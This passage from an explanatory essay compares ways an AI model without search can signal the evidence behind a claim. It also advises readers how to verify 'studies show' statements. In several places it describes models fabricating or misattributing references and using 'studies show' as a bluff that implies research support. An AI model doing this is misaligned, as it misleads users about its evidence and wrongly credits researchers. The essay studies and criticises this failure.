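A reference that is nearly right can still help a reader find the paper. Most of the faulty references that Niimi got from GPT-4.1 matched a real paper, and a reader could often have found it by searching for the title, even if the volume or co-authors were wrong. A model could make this easier by giving only the title and first author, which it is more likely to get right than the page numbers or DOI.

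This works well for verbal recall because the Cepeda review is famous. For mathematics, one reference could falsely suggest agreement unless the model also said what the review found.

A model that names the likeliest reference for the "I'm not sure" result could easily name the wrong paper. Sohn and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kim and others whose title begins "I'm Not Sure, But...". That paper is real and addresses a closely related question, so a model might name it, but it isn't the source of the result. The reader would get a citation that doesn't support the claim, and the wrong researchers would get the credit. Naming the likeliest reference is therefore most reliable for well-known claims, which readers could check fairly easily anyway, and least reliable when only one paper is the right source.

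The pilot suggests that admitting doubt leads more people to check, but the warning may still not protect readers much. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text that a model had written. They trusted the model less when an interface showed which claims had support than when it gave ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much. They were working under time pressure, as many users of chat assistants are.

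#### Saying "studies show"

"Studies show" can be honest shorthand for a real consensus. Hundreds of comparisons support the claim about verbal recall, and someone who wants to know how to study may not care which review collected them. The phrase indicates that the advice comes from research rather than tradition or the assistant's opinion, which the claim alone wouldn't indicate. It also can't send the person looking for a paper that doesn't exist, as an uncertain reference can.

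But the reader can't tell this case from a bluff. The table uses the same two words for a well-tested effect, a contested one and a result from six people. How much the phrase should raise a reader's confidence depends on how selectively the model uses it:

odds after the phrase = odds before × P(phrase | research supports the claim) ÷ P(phrase | research doesn't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a model's claims on some subject have research behind them. If the model writes "studies show" before 60% of those claims and 20% of the others, the phrase triples the odds that a claim has research behind it, raising the probability from 70% to 87.5%. If it writes the phrase before 60% of both groups, the probability stays at 70%, and the phrase doesn't help readers judge whether research supports a claim.

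A reader can't tell from one answer which kind of model wrote it. A developer could find out by checking a sample of the model's claims with and without "studies show". Until someone does, defending the phrase as shorthand relies on an assumption about the model that readers can't check.

#### Stating the claim plainly

A model can state a claim plainly, without implying support from research that may not exist. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemic Alignment* that when an answer has no citation, the user has only the model's word for it. A plain claim at least makes this obvious, while "studies show" can hide it. Plain claims are often enough for common knowledge, and citing a source for every sentence would make the answer tedious to read.

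The claim about verbal recall is close to common knowledge, so little is lost by stating it plainly. The mathematics claim sounds just as settled when stated plainly, but the results are mixed, and a model could say so without naming anyone. The claim about "I'm not sure" rests on a preliminary result, and stating it plainly presents that result as a general fact about people, which is the kind of generic claim that Peters and Chin-Yee warn about.

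#### Describing the basis

A model could instead say, "This is the usual textbook view; I cannot name a study with confidence." The reader then knows where to look and what is missing. This claim is also easier to refute than "studies show". If several textbooks on memory don't mention spacing, the model was wrong about the textbook view, whereas a failed search for unspecified studies proves very little.

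This policy helps most with the other two claims. A student who reads "I recall mixed results" has reason not to rely on spacing alone for mathematics. "I recall one small experiment" is a warning against relying heavily on the result.

A model can't easily identify what kind of support a claim has, because training leaves no record of where it learned something. A description such as "the usual textbook view" also comes from memory and can be wrong. For example, a model trained on many web pages that repeat one experiment's result might describe that result as a consensus. Such descriptions are also uninformative if they appear in every answer.

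A model could also say too often that it can't name a study. Clark and colleagues describe a trade-off between error (false beliefs) and ignorance (a lack of true ones). If a model says it can't name a study when it could have named the Cepeda review correctly, the reader avoids a possible error but loses a useful source.

Describing the basis still seems the best default when the model has low confidence in its references, because it is the only one of the four policies that lets the reader know both what kind of evidence to expect and that the reference is missing. It also combines well with naming a source. For verbal recall, a model could say, "This is the usual textbook view. I think the main review is by Cepeda and colleagues, from 2006, but look it up before you cite it." No experiment has yet compared the four policies on the same claims and readers, so this recommendation is a judgement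 from indirect evidence.

### Turning "studies show" into a claim you can check

When an assistant without a search tool answers with "studies show", the reader can ask what researchers call the effect and then search for that term elsewhere. This is safer than asking "Which studies?", because the assistant would have to produce references from memory and might fabricate them. A model is more likely to get a common technical term right than the details of a particular paper, and if the term is wrong, the reader will soon find out.

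The useful search terms for spaced practice are "spacing effect" and "distributed practice". The second is in the title of the Cepeda review, so a reader who searched titles only for "spaced practice" would miss that review.

Next, the model could make the claim specific enough for a study to contradict it. "Studies show that spaced practice works" could become "Students who spread their study over several days score higher on a later test than students who spend the same time in one session." This version includes the people, the comparison and the outcome, so the reader can see whether a paper tested the same thing.

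A review article is usually a better place to start than a single study, because it also reports the studies that found nothing. Adding "review" or "meta-analysis" (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) to the search helps find one. It also helps to search for the exception that matters to the reader. For a student with an algebra exam, searching for "distributed practice" and "mathematics" together is more useful than reading another review of studies on word lists.

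Readers should look up the source outside the conversation. They can check whether a paper exists on PubMed, Crossref or Google Scholar, and can often learn from the abstract who took part and what the researchers found. If a search finds nothing, the claim may still be true, since the search terms may be wrong or the work may be hard to find. But until readers find a source, their only evidence for the claim is the model's answer.

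Some users try to avoid this work with standing instructions such as "cite reputable sources". Clark and colleagues found that people share such prompts online without measuring whether they work. Asking for citations could backfire with a model that has no search tool. In Naboulsi's tests, such requests led to more fabricated references, while encouragement to admit uncertainty led to fewer. A better instruction would be: "If you can't name a source with confidence, say what kind of evidence you have in mind and what I should search for."

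A reader checking the claim about "I'm not sure" might find the paper by Sohn and colleagues by searching for "verbalized uncertainty" and "citation". They could learn from the abstract alone that the result came from six participants.
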